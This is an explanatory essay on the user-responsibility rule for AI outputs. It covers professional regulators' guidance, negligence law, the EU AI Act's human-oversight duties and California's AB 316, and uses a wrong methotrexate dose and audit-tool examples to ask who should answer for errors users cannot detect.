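# Whether users can be held responsible for AI outputs they cannot evaluate

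## What the rule says and what it means to be unable to evaluate an output

Doctors, auditors, lawyers and members of the public now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft documents and answer questions, and some of the outputs are wrong and lead to harm. Many regulators, legislators and companies apply a user-responsibility rule, under which the person who uses an AI system answers for its output as if it were their own work. The rule extends an old arrangement in which a solicitor who signs a letter answers for it even if a trainee wrote the draft. But the solicitor can usually tell a good draft from a bad one, and many people who use AI systems cannot. Some would keep responsibility with the professional, or with users and deployers generally. Others would move it to the institution that chose the system or to the company that built it.

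The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, states the rule in its usual form in its announcement *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026): "the human auditor is always accountable". Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, applies the same rule to software that writes up consultations. Under its *Case studies*, the practitioner stays responsible for the record, and for accepting or rejecting a diagnosis that the tool suggests, whatever errors the technology makes. Sellers also put the rule into contracts. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

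A *user* is the person who asks for, reads or acts on an AI output. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work or offers it to customers, such as a hospital or a bank. A *developer* is the company that builds an AI model or an application based on one. The roles can overlap. For example, a family doctor who buys a note-taking tool for a one-person practice is both user and deployer. Regulators also use the term *human in the loop*, which the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines as a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. The term applies to anyone in that position, whether or not they can do the job.

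Suppose a patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. People with this condition take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Someone asks an AI assistant for the dose, and it answers "ten milligrams once a day". The answer is fluent and ten milligrams is an ordinary amount, but "day" should be "week". A hospital doctor reads the answer while writing a prescription, a care assistant with no medical training reads it in a residential home, and the patient reads it at home. In its plain form, the user-responsibility rule treats all three the same way.

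### Four meanings of "responsible"

The doctor may have to answer to a regulator, which can demand an explanation, issue a warning or take away a licence. It can do so even if nobody was harmed, for instance because a pharmacist stopped the prescription. This kind of responsibility applies only to people with a professional licence, so it does not cover the patient or, in England, the care assistant.

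Responsibility can also mean having to compensate a third party for harm. The person at fault often isn't the one who pays, because employers usually have to pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness at work, and insurers then cover the employers.

If the patient follows the answer at home and falls ill, no third party is harmed, and the only question is whether the patient can pass any of the loss on to someone else. If not, the patient bears it, even though no court has found that the patient did something wrong. This form of user responsibility is easy to overlook because it involves no hearing and no payment.

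Lastly, moral blame normally requires that a person knew or could have known what was wrong and had some control over what happened.

Being unable to evaluate the output counts differently in each case. It mostly, but not fully, excuses someone from blame, since people can be at fault for relying on something they knew they could not judge. It is a poor excuse before a regulator, because a doctor who pleads that they had no means of checking a dose has come close to admitting the charge. A rule written for one purpose also does not settle the others. The FRC's statement covers an auditor's standing with the regulator, not who compensates an investor after a bad audit. Practitioners have reason to find this confusing. In September 2026, a British government commission concluded that healthcare professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on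 AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*).

### How the law assigns the cost

Most claims for compensation of this kind rest on *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care. A *duty of care* is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The injured person has to prove four things. In the doctor's case they would run as follows:

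- **Duty:** the doctor owed the patient reasonable care. This is rarely in doubt between doctor and patient.
- **Breach:** the doctor fell short of it, because a reasonably competent doctor would have noticed that a daily dose was wrong.
- **Causation:** the lapse led to the harm. The claim fails if the patient never took the tablets.
- **Loss:** the patient suffered an injury or some other damage that the law recognises.

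The user's inability matters mainly at the second step. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in that role would have done, and pay little attention to what this particular person could manage. English courts, for example, hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. So it does not help the doctor to say that they never learned about methotrexate. The same standard can also protect a user. If no reasonable doctor could have spotted the error, the doctor was not careless in missing it, and the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor. A court would not expect the care assistant to know pharmacology, but it might ask whether a reasonable assistant would have telephoned a nurse, and whether the home was careless in giving untrained staff the tool.

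*Strict liability* is liability for harm that does not depend on proof of carelessness. *Product liability* is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. In many countries it is strict to some degree, so the claimant must prove the defect and the harm but not that anyone was careless. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product. An institution such as a hospital may also owe a *non-delegable duty*, for which it remains responsible even when someone or something else does the work. *Contributory negligence*, the claimant's own carelessness, can reduce the award against any defendant. An example is ignoring a pharmacy label marked "once a week".

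### Five reasons why a user cannot evaluate an output

Lack of expertise is the obvious reason a user might be unable to evaluate an output. The care assistant does not know that methotrexate is taken weekly, and nothing in the sentence gives them a reason to check the dosing schedule.

Experts struggle to evaluate an output when they have no access to the sources or reasoning behind it. A rheumatologist who knows methotrexate well may read an AI summary of a long patient file and not know that it left out an abnormal kidney test. The FRC lists omissions among the typical defects of language models, along with hallucinations (information that the model has made up), distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch because the missing information is not on the page.

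Time is a separate obstacle, because the rheumatologist has to read the file to check the summary properly, and after that the summary is of little use. An employer who buys a tool to save reading time and also expects staff to verify everything it produces is making incompatible demands.

Users with reduced capacity, such as children, people with dementia or people in a suicidal crisis, may be unable to weigh even a plain warning. Users who simply lack knowledge may need only a line advising them to ask a pharmacist.

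Finally, experts cannot check some outputs by reading them, however much time they have. If a hospital system puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 14% when the true figure is 30%, no doctor can see the error by looking at the patient and the number. Finding it would require comparing many such predictions with what later happened to the patients. Systems that work through a task in many steps raise a similar problem, because the reader sees only the final conclusion. The FRC warns that small errors can grow as one component passes its output to the next, and that information can become distorted even when every component works as it should.

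These obstacles call for different remedies from different parties. Professional bodies can require training, developers can build tools that display their sources, and employers can set how many cases a doctor sees in a shift. If the obstacle is that the user is in crisis, training can't remove it while the crisis lasts. Only someone with the records of many patients, usually the hospital or the developer, can find out whether the sepsis score works.

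A defender of the rule can reply that a person who cannot judge an output is still free not to use it, and so is responsible for the decision to rely on it. This is a fair point about the hospital doctor, who can consult reference books and a pharmacist. It has less force for a care assistant whose employer has told staff to follow the tablet, or for a patient whose alternative at two in the morning is no advice at all. The reply also assumes that users know when they cannot judge an output, and AI systems give them little help in recognising this.

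### How often models guess

A model that does not know an answer can decline to give one, which tells the user that it has no answer. Or it can give a wrong answer in the same assured prose as a right one. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often the second happens. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm uses 3,000 open-answer questions. The subjects include health, law, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's measure, the hallucination rate, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

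Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's next release did worse, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November.

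These rates can be used to estimate how often a user would see a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%. It therefore answered a little under 5% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its 50% rate, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Caution has a drawback, though, since Gemini 4 Argon, with the lowest rate of all, answered only about 48% of the questions correctly.

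The questions are hard. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, it dropped those that had become too easy, and the error rate on everyday queries is surely lower. A leading model probably knows how often people take methotrexate, but a user cannot safely infer that from how capable the model seems on other tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Competence on hard questions is therefore weaker evidence of competence on easy ones than it would be with a human adviser.

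### Automation bias

Even users who could catch an error often don't. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Research on it began largely in aviation, as flight computers took over navigation and fault diagnosis and left pilots to supervise. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite other information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor who copies the daily dose makes an error of commission, while a doctor who overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared makes an error of omission.

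The worry behind the concept is older than the term. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with tiring supervision and rare but critical interventions, while the skills needed to intervene fade from lack of practice. Later work added that people tend to watch an aid less carefully the more reliable it has been. A model that gets 999 out of 1,000 doses right does far less harm than a poor one, but if this tendency holds, its user is also less likely to notice the one mistake. Experiments have found this bias in experts as well as novices, so a professional qualification does not guarantee that a user will catch an error.

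### Who could have caught the wrong dose

Of the three readers, the hospital doctor is the best placed to catch the error. Weekly dosing of methotrexate is standard medical knowledge, a reference book is close by, and a pharmacist will normally see the prescription. If the doctor misses the error, the likely reason is haste or automation bias. The doctor's advantage would be much smaller if the error involved a rare drug or an adjustment for a kidney result the doctor never saw.

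The care assistant could not have recognised the error from the sentence alone, but could perhaps have caught it by checking the medication chart. The home should have a chart with "weekly" on it, and the assistant would not need to know pharmacology to notice that the two documents disagree. This depends on whether the chart is to hand and whether the assistant has been told to trust the chart or the tablet.

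The patient has less training than the doctor but knows what they have been taking for the past year, which the doctor may not. A patient who is used to the drug and has a labelled box might well question "once a day", but one who started the drug yesterday, or who is feverish and confused, might not.

Other people had a chance to catch the error before any of the three readers saw it. The hospital or the care home could have chosen a tool that checks every dose against an approved list of medicines. The developer could have asked the model the same question thousands of times, in different wordings, and counted the wrong answers. None of the three readers could have run that test or known whether the developer had.

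## The case for holding the professional responsible

The hospital doctor who copied the daily dose of methotrexate could not have tested the AI assistant beforehand, but would still have to answer for the prescription. Under the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors in the United Kingdom are responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority issued a formal warning to solicitors in England and Wales in August. Its *Misuse of AI* (2026) starts from the point that AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor stays accountable whatever tool produced the work. In audit, the Financial Reporting Council holds to account both the firm and its Responsible Individual, who signs the audit report on the firm's behalf.

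Regulators agree that the professional is responsible, but they differ considerably on what the professional must do with an output before relying on it. Some expect knowledge that the professional may have no way of getting.

### What regulators ask professionals to do

Lawyers had guidance as early as July 2024, when the American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states follow, issued Formal Opinion 512. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI tool they use, or help from someone who has it, and must not rely on its output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less when using a specialist legal tool, particularly if past experience with it gives good reason to trust the results.

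An article in the National Law Review calls this allowance wrong, and there is good reason to doubt the allowance, because lawyers know only about the tool's errors that they noticed. If the tool once left out an important case and nobody found out, the lawyer remembers that occasion as a success.

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, the specialist advocates of England and Wales, later issued stricter guidance. Its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), which took effect in May, treats using AI as outsourcing, and barristers remain as responsible for the work as if they had sent it to an outside contractor. They should verify outputs independently before using them, even outputs from specialist legal tools. A barrister who lets AI replace ordinary legal research risks breaking the rule against recklessly misleading people. The guidance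 also calls for "absolute caution" with agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own outputs.

California may put a similar duty into its binding rules. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider this, and a bar committee approved draft amendments the following March. One would require lawyers to verify every AI output, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). In May, the article described the amendments as far from final.

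Medical regulators leave more to the doctor's judgement. The GMC sets no checking procedure, but expects doctors to discuss a tool's uncertainties with patients and to report incidents that put anyone at risk. The Medical Council of New Zealand says in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* that doctors should be satisfied that the tool is safe and suitable for the patient. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States, adopted a policy in 2024 under which a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

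In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026), the General Pharmaceutical Council expects pharmacists in Great Britain to train on the AI tools they use, understand the tools' limitations and biases, review outputs for accuracy, and explain to patients how AI is involved in their care. The council does not assess the tools itself.

Surveyors have the most prescriptive rules. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has bound its members worldwide to a standard on AI since 9 March 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the standard, which requires a surveyor to decide whether an AI output that materially affects the service is reliable, and to record that decision in writing. The surveyor must record any assumptions, each concern about the output, the reason for the concern and whether anything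 could reduce it, and then conclude whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. If it is not good enough, the client must be told in writing.

RICS makes an exception for tools that produce outputs in bulk. Firms need not examine each output, but they must check random samples at regular intervals, and they stay accountable for every output. A firm can use a sample to estimate how many outputs are wrong, but not to identify all the wrong ones. If it checks 50 of 2,000 outputs and finds one error, it should expect about 40 errors in the batch. It is accountable for all of them, including those it could find only by checking more outputs.

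The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five British and Irish institutes, published a draft *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) in June. It has not yet published a final version. Under the draft, accountants should always verify AI-generated data against authoritative sources and treat pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output as a threat to their professional ethics. If no safeguard reduces such a threat to an acceptable level, they must decline the work or stop it.

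The CCAB wrote this draft with AI tools, disclosed this and accepted full responsibility for it. Its ethics group and technical specialists from the member bodies checked the text before publication. They were reviewing a short document about their own code of ethics and could check it against the code. It would be hard to find more favourable conditions for the user-responsibility rule.

The case for holding the professional responsible is weaker when a regulator expects the user to understand the tool as well as its output. The Bar Standards Board expects barristers to understand how a generative tool was created and trained, including the scope of its training data. Yet the FRC accepts that audit firms, the largest of which employ thousands of people, usually cannot get a language model's training data from its supplier. A self-employed barrister is unlikely to get more than a general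 description from the supplier's website. The RICS standard, by Pullinger and Rowlands, is more realistic. It requires a firm to ask the supplier in writing about the training data and the supplier's own liability, and to record the gap as a risk if the supplier won't answer. A firm can at least do this, although recording the gap leaves it no better informed about the tool.

### Why the professional should answer

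The argument for the rule applies even if the professional does not catch every error. A client who hires a solicitor usually has no contract with the company behind the solicitor's software, did not choose the software, and may not know that the solicitor uses it. The solicitor chose it, or at least chose to rely on it. Similarly, a barrister who outsources research to a contractor cannot tell the client to take up any mistakes with the contractor.

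The licence matters because it gives a regulator some power over the person who holds it. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and trust in the profession* (2026) traces public trust in accountants to their ethics, competence and commitment to the public interest, and to a system of oversight and discipline. An AI model might match an accountant's competence on a given task, but no tribunal can suspend it or order it to retrain. The licence also certifies that its holder has reached a certain standard, so a client can reasonably rely on someone they have just met.

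Insurance addresses the separate worry that the person at fault cannot pay. A professional with indemnity insurance can compensate the client, and premiums spread the cost across the profession. Insurers can also reward careful firms. McArdle and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI accountability in professional services* that AI use may become easier to insure where a firm can show that it assessed the risks and supervised the work, and that undocumented use may cause problems when a claim arises. However, clients can't assume that a firm's insurance covers its use of AI. The surveyors' standard requires firms to tell clients how far their insurance covers AI, but only "if available".

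Professionals also know things about their clients that a model does not. A rheumatologist may remember that a patient mixed up two medications last winter. An auditor who has worked with a company for three years will find it odd if a summary of its board minutes omits the lawsuit that worried the directors all spring. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* argues similarly that surveyors use their judgement to frame the task at the start and take responsibility for the result at the end, and that an AI system can do neither.

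Holding the professional responsible gives the client one person who must answer for the harm. An injured patient may be unable to find out whether a wrong dose came from the model, the hospital's settings or the way the doctor phrased the question. If each party could blame the others, the patient might recover nothing. Under this rule, the patient complains about the doctor, and it is up to the doctor's side to pursue the supplier. But contracts such as OpenAI's business terms make the customer responsible for the outputs, so a firm that compensates its client may have no one to recover the money from.

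These reasons do not all justify the same degree of responsibility. Training and knowledge of the client are reasons to expect a professional to notice errors, and so to blame them when they don't. Insurance and the need for a single contact are reasons to make the professional pay even for an error that nobody in their position could have noticed. Negligence law usually doesn't make them pay for such errors, because it requires only reasonable care. A client who hears that the professional is "always accountable" may therefore expect more than the law provides.

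### When the auditor can check the output

The FRC has gone further than other regulators in working out how much checking is enough. Its guidance is for the technical teams that build and approve AI tools inside audit firms. These teams can reduce the risk of a bad output in four ways: designing the tool well, testing it on a particular task before release, training staff and controlling how they use it, and having a person review what it produces. A firm can rely less on one of these if it relies more on another. For example, if a tool consistently does well in tests, its output can be reviewed less closely.

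The American Bar Association makes a similar allowance for trusted legal tools, but it lets users rely on their own experience with a tool, whereas the FRC bases the lighter review on organised testing in which someone deliberately looks for errors.

Review is of little use unless the reviewer is competent to do it. The FRC expects reviewers to be able to identify potential deficiencies in the output, which for some tasks means bringing in a specialist. It also describes ways to do more than read the output through. For example, if a tool lists ways a company's accounts might be wrong, the auditor can draw up a separate list and compare the two. This takes effort, but it can reveal an item missing from the tool's list that the auditor might never have thought of while reading it.

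Firms can use a tool even if they cannot inspect parts of it, such as the model's training data or a supplier's code, but they may need to test its outputs more heavily. The tests should be varied, because it is hard to predict where an opaque system will do badly. They can cover ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, relying on trials that measure how often the drugs fail.

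The guidance includes two worked examples, both about a hypothetical audit firm. In the first, the firm builds a tool to summarise a company's board minutes. Auditors read minutes for clues to where the accounts might be wrong, such as discussion of a customer dispute or a struggling subsidiary. The tool divides the minutes into labelled passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the whole period and combines the results. Each part of the summary cites the passages behind it. Staff must use prompts that a specialist team wrote and tested.

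After all this, the firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must also look more closely at the passages behind anything that is surprising or affects the risk assessment.

The user-responsibility rule works well here because almost nothing prevents the auditor from evaluating the output. The auditor understands company accounts, has the minutes, and can read them in a reasonable time. The auditor can even find an omission, since the missing item is in the minutes. If the auditor reads both the output and the minutes and still overlooks a major lawsuit, it is fair to ask why.

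An auditor who reads the full minutes as well as the AI summary loses most of the time that a summary normally saves. If the minutes take five hours to read and the summary takes half an hour, the job might now take five and a half hours instead of five. The benefit has to come from the quality of the reading, because the auditor knows where to slow down and the tool may pick up a theme that is scattered over several meetings. In the FRC's example, the firm considers whether a more complex system could make the full reading unnecessary. It decides against this because it doubts that current models could be consistent enough and finds it more efficient to have the auditor read the minutes. Better models could change that judgement. The auditor would then save the five hours, but would lose the direct check that makes it fair to hold them responsible.

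Reading the minutes is not a perfect safeguard either, because an auditor who sees the summary first may read them with its emphasis in mind and miss what it left out. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed that the FRC gave automation bias only a single paragraph. His criticism is slightly harsh, since the term appears in several other places in the guidance, but the FRC mostly tells firms to make staff aware of the bias and never explains how a reviewer might avoid it.

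### When review may not find the error

The FRC acknowledges that human review may not reliably find errors in some outputs, and lists this among the reasons a firm might set stricter rules on when and how staff use a tool. The firm could limit the tool to certain tasks, require approved prompts or specify who reviews the results. The guidance does not forbid such tools and leaves the decision to the firm's professional judgement. It also does not explain how to divide responsibility for an error that the reviewer had little chance of finding.

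In the second example, the firm uses AI to choose which sales contracts to audit. A contract can lead a company to record revenue too early, for example because the customer has a right to a refund. The tool extracts terms such as refunds, bonuses and contingent payments from every contract. It also assesses harder questions, including whether the company's obligations under a contract are distinct from one another. It then calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

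Nobody checks the score of each contract. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the selected contracts. The tool also refers uncertain cases to a person. The most worrying error is a low score on a risky contract, because the auditor will probably never open it and so an individual auditor has almost no chance of catching the mistake.

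It can still be reasonable to use the tool, because an audit that relies on samples misses things too. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts and has accounted for 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who tests 50 at random will find one of the 20 on average. If the tool selects 50 that include 12 of them, the audit is much better, even though the tool has missed eight. Auditors often choose their samples partly by risk, so the real improvement would be smaller. The FRC uses this reasoning when it lets firms tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to go wrong.

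However, the rule now means something different for the person using the tool. In the board-minutes example, the auditor answers for the summary because they compared it with the source. In the contract example, the auditor can answer for following the firm's method and staying alert, but only the firm knows how well the tool did in testing. The FRC names both firms and Responsible Individuals as accountable but does not specify what each answers for.

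Small firms may be unable to do the testing, though they have the same accountability as global firms. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics at ICAEW, pointed out that the guidance assumes teams of technology and methodology specialists, which small firms don't have. These firms depend heavily on suppliers. Clark added that most AI in audit currently comes as a feature of products firms already use, and would have liked more advice on what to ask suppliers.

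The CCAB's *Draft case studies on the ethical use of AI* (2026) describe a mid-sized firm whose new audit platform flags some transactions at a retailer's stores as high risk. When the retailer's finance director asks why, the audit manager can only reply that the AI system identified them as anomalous. The platform has also captured incomplete data from part of the retailer's systems, and junior auditors have stopped looking for risks that it did not flag.

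The CCAB suggests that the firm train the team, ask the supplier for plainer explanations, test the flagged transactions by hand and combine the platform with traditional testing. The last suggestion is the most useful, because retesting the flagged transactions cannot reveal what the platform missed. The CCAB doesn't advise the firm to suspend the platform in the meantime, although its draft statement would require accountants to stop work if they could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

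### Working outside a specialism

A professional licence covers a much wider field than any one person's expertise. A family solicitor can legally draft a clause that divides a pension, and a general practitioner can legally treat a rare skin disease. If they use AI for these tasks, they may be little better than a member of the public at judging the result.

Professional codes deal with this sensibly. The GMC expects doctors to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them, and the American Bar Association lets lawyers draw on other people's expertise about AI. Suppose the pension clause is wrong in a way that no family solicitor would have noticed. The solicitor may still be at fault for failing to consult a pensions lawyer, because they were able to evaluate the earlier decision to take on the task alone.

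This answer works only if professionals notice that they have left their own field, and AI makes that harder. A solicitor who knew little about pensions used to struggle to write a pensions clause, and that difficulty warned them that they lacked the expertise. AI can now produce a fluent draft in seconds, without that warning. The answer also assumes that a specialist is available. A doctor on a remote island at the weekend may have to choose between an AI suggestion they cannot fully judge and their own unaided guess, and refusing the suggestion might be worse for the patient. It would be fairer to judge the doctor on whether they used the suggestion as carefully as other doctors would have in the same position and told the patient how uncertain it was.

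### When the employer chooses the tool

The argument from choice is much weaker for employees. If a hospital builds an AI summariser into its records system, its doctors have to use it or give up much of the system. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports that MDDUS, an organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims, found concern among doctors that badly implemented tools would leave clinicians responsible for errors in AI outputs.

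Some regulators already divide responsibility in these cases. The GMC expects whoever created, tested or updated a technology to remain responsible for that work, whether they are developers, employers or doctors, while the doctor who uses it is responsible for the decisions made with it. The GPhC makes pharmacy owners responsible for investigating whether a tool is safe, training their staff and monitoring how the tool performs, and inspectors can ask for proof.

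The SRA advises solicitors who work inside companies to take particular care. It warns them that the company's AI tools may not suit legal work and that their employer's enthusiasm for AI may conflict with their professional duties.

An employee who distrusts a tool can raise the matter, as the GMC advises, or decline the work, as the CCAB requires in serious cases. Both can be difficult in practice. A salaried pharmacist whose employer has built AI into the dispensing system may be unable to dispense without using it. Reporting a concern puts it on record and may help the pharmacist in a later hearing, but the system stays in use in the meantime.

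In principle, employees can still overrule the tool. Many of the doctors interviewed for the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* felt confident that they could override an AI system, and accepted that they remained responsible for patients. That confidence is reasonable when a suggestion conflicts with something the doctor can see, but it does not help with a hidden error like the one in the sepsis score.

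An employed professional can therefore fairly be held responsible for how they used the tool. A doctor who ignores a medication chart that contradicts the AI is at fault, regardless of who bought the system. The case for holding the same doctor responsible for a hidden fault in the system is much weaker, because the doctor didn't choose the system and had no way to test it.

Regulators have had few chances to draw this line. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a British health-service publication. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The regulator of nurses and midwives had received five referrals in total, only one of which had led to a full investigation.

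The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. One of its main concerns is invented citations, for which courts have already sanctioned lawyers. But a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, so a regulator can discipline someone for citing a fictitious one without deciding how to treat a careful professional who relied on an output they could not evaluate.

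## How legislation and general law place responsibility on users and deployers

Professional regulators can discipline the doctor who copied the daily dose of methotrexate, but not the care assistant or the employer who told staff to follow the tablet's instructions. Legislation can cover all three. The European Union will require deployers to appoint competent people to oversee certain AI systems. California and Utah stop defendants from blaming the AI. A bill in Ohio would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for any harm it causes. Another in the US Congress would protect developers from lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their product. England has no comparable statute, so its courts would mostly apply the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

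These laws differ in what they expect the user to understand and in what an injured person can recover if the user understood too little.

### Requiring a competent overseer

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who is creditworthy. Others are part of products that the EU already regulates, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a question about methotrexate would usually fall outside both groups.

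Article 14 of the Act deals with developers, which it calls providers. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
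- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

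The Act therefore requires the provider and the deployer to put someone in place who can evaluate the output, rather than assuming that the user can. An employer who gave this job to an untrained care assistant would break the law even if nobody came to harm. The overseer also needs authority. A pharmacist may be competent to see that a dispensing system is wrong, but cannot do what the Act expects of an overseer if the employer does not allow staff to override it.

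However, competence and authority are not enough to catch a hidden error like the one in the sepsis score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a radiologist who corrects one patient's report from a developer who monitors a system's performance over many cases. Only the second kind of oversight would reveal such an error. Article 14 allows for this kind, since it refers to detecting anomalies, but a provider might offer little more than a manual and an override button. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

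The Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for reducing this bias as asymmetric, because the Act names the bias in the provider's duties. But the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with the technical standards that companies need in order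 to comply.

Systems in a listed use that reach the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act requiring a competent overseer.

These duties would help regulators more than injured people, because the Act lets authorities impose fines but does not give injured people a claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability and then dropped it, so injured people have to rely on national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. In a negligence claim, a patient could point to an untrained overseer as evidence that the hospital was careless. But the patient would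 still have to show that a competent overseer would have prevented the harm, which the patient cannot do in the case of the sepsis score.

### Barring the defence that the AI acted alone

California's Assembly Bill 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

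Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, wanted companies that benefit from AI to vet AI products before using them and to be responsible for the harm AI may cause. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, feared that technology companies would otherwise spend decades in court arguing that the AI was responsible instead of them. The law is preventive, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument, though an airline had tried a version of it in Canada and lost.

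TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim but thought the bill went too far. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI system, including evidence of who else was at fault. The concern was reasonable, because a defendant may need to explain how a system behaved to show that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the *comparative fault* of others, meaning each party's share of the blame.

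Suppose a Californian care home's AI assistant gives the wrong methotrexate dose, a care assistant follows it, and the resident's family sues the home. The law bars both the home and the software company from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The home can still argue that the error was unforeseeable, or that the company is mostly to blame. The company can reply that the home should never have let untrained staff rely on its product.

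The family must still prove every part of its case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make claimants' cases easier to prove. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought claimants might win more often and bring more cases. The Initiative's view is more convincing, because nobody could name a case in which the forbidden argument had worked.

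Under AB 316, there is no presumption that a user can or cannot evaluate an AI output. A care assistant who gave a dose recommended by an AI can still argue that they had no reason to doubt it. That is fair to the care assistant, but if the care home was also careful, the harmed resident's family will recover nothing unless they have a claim against the developer.

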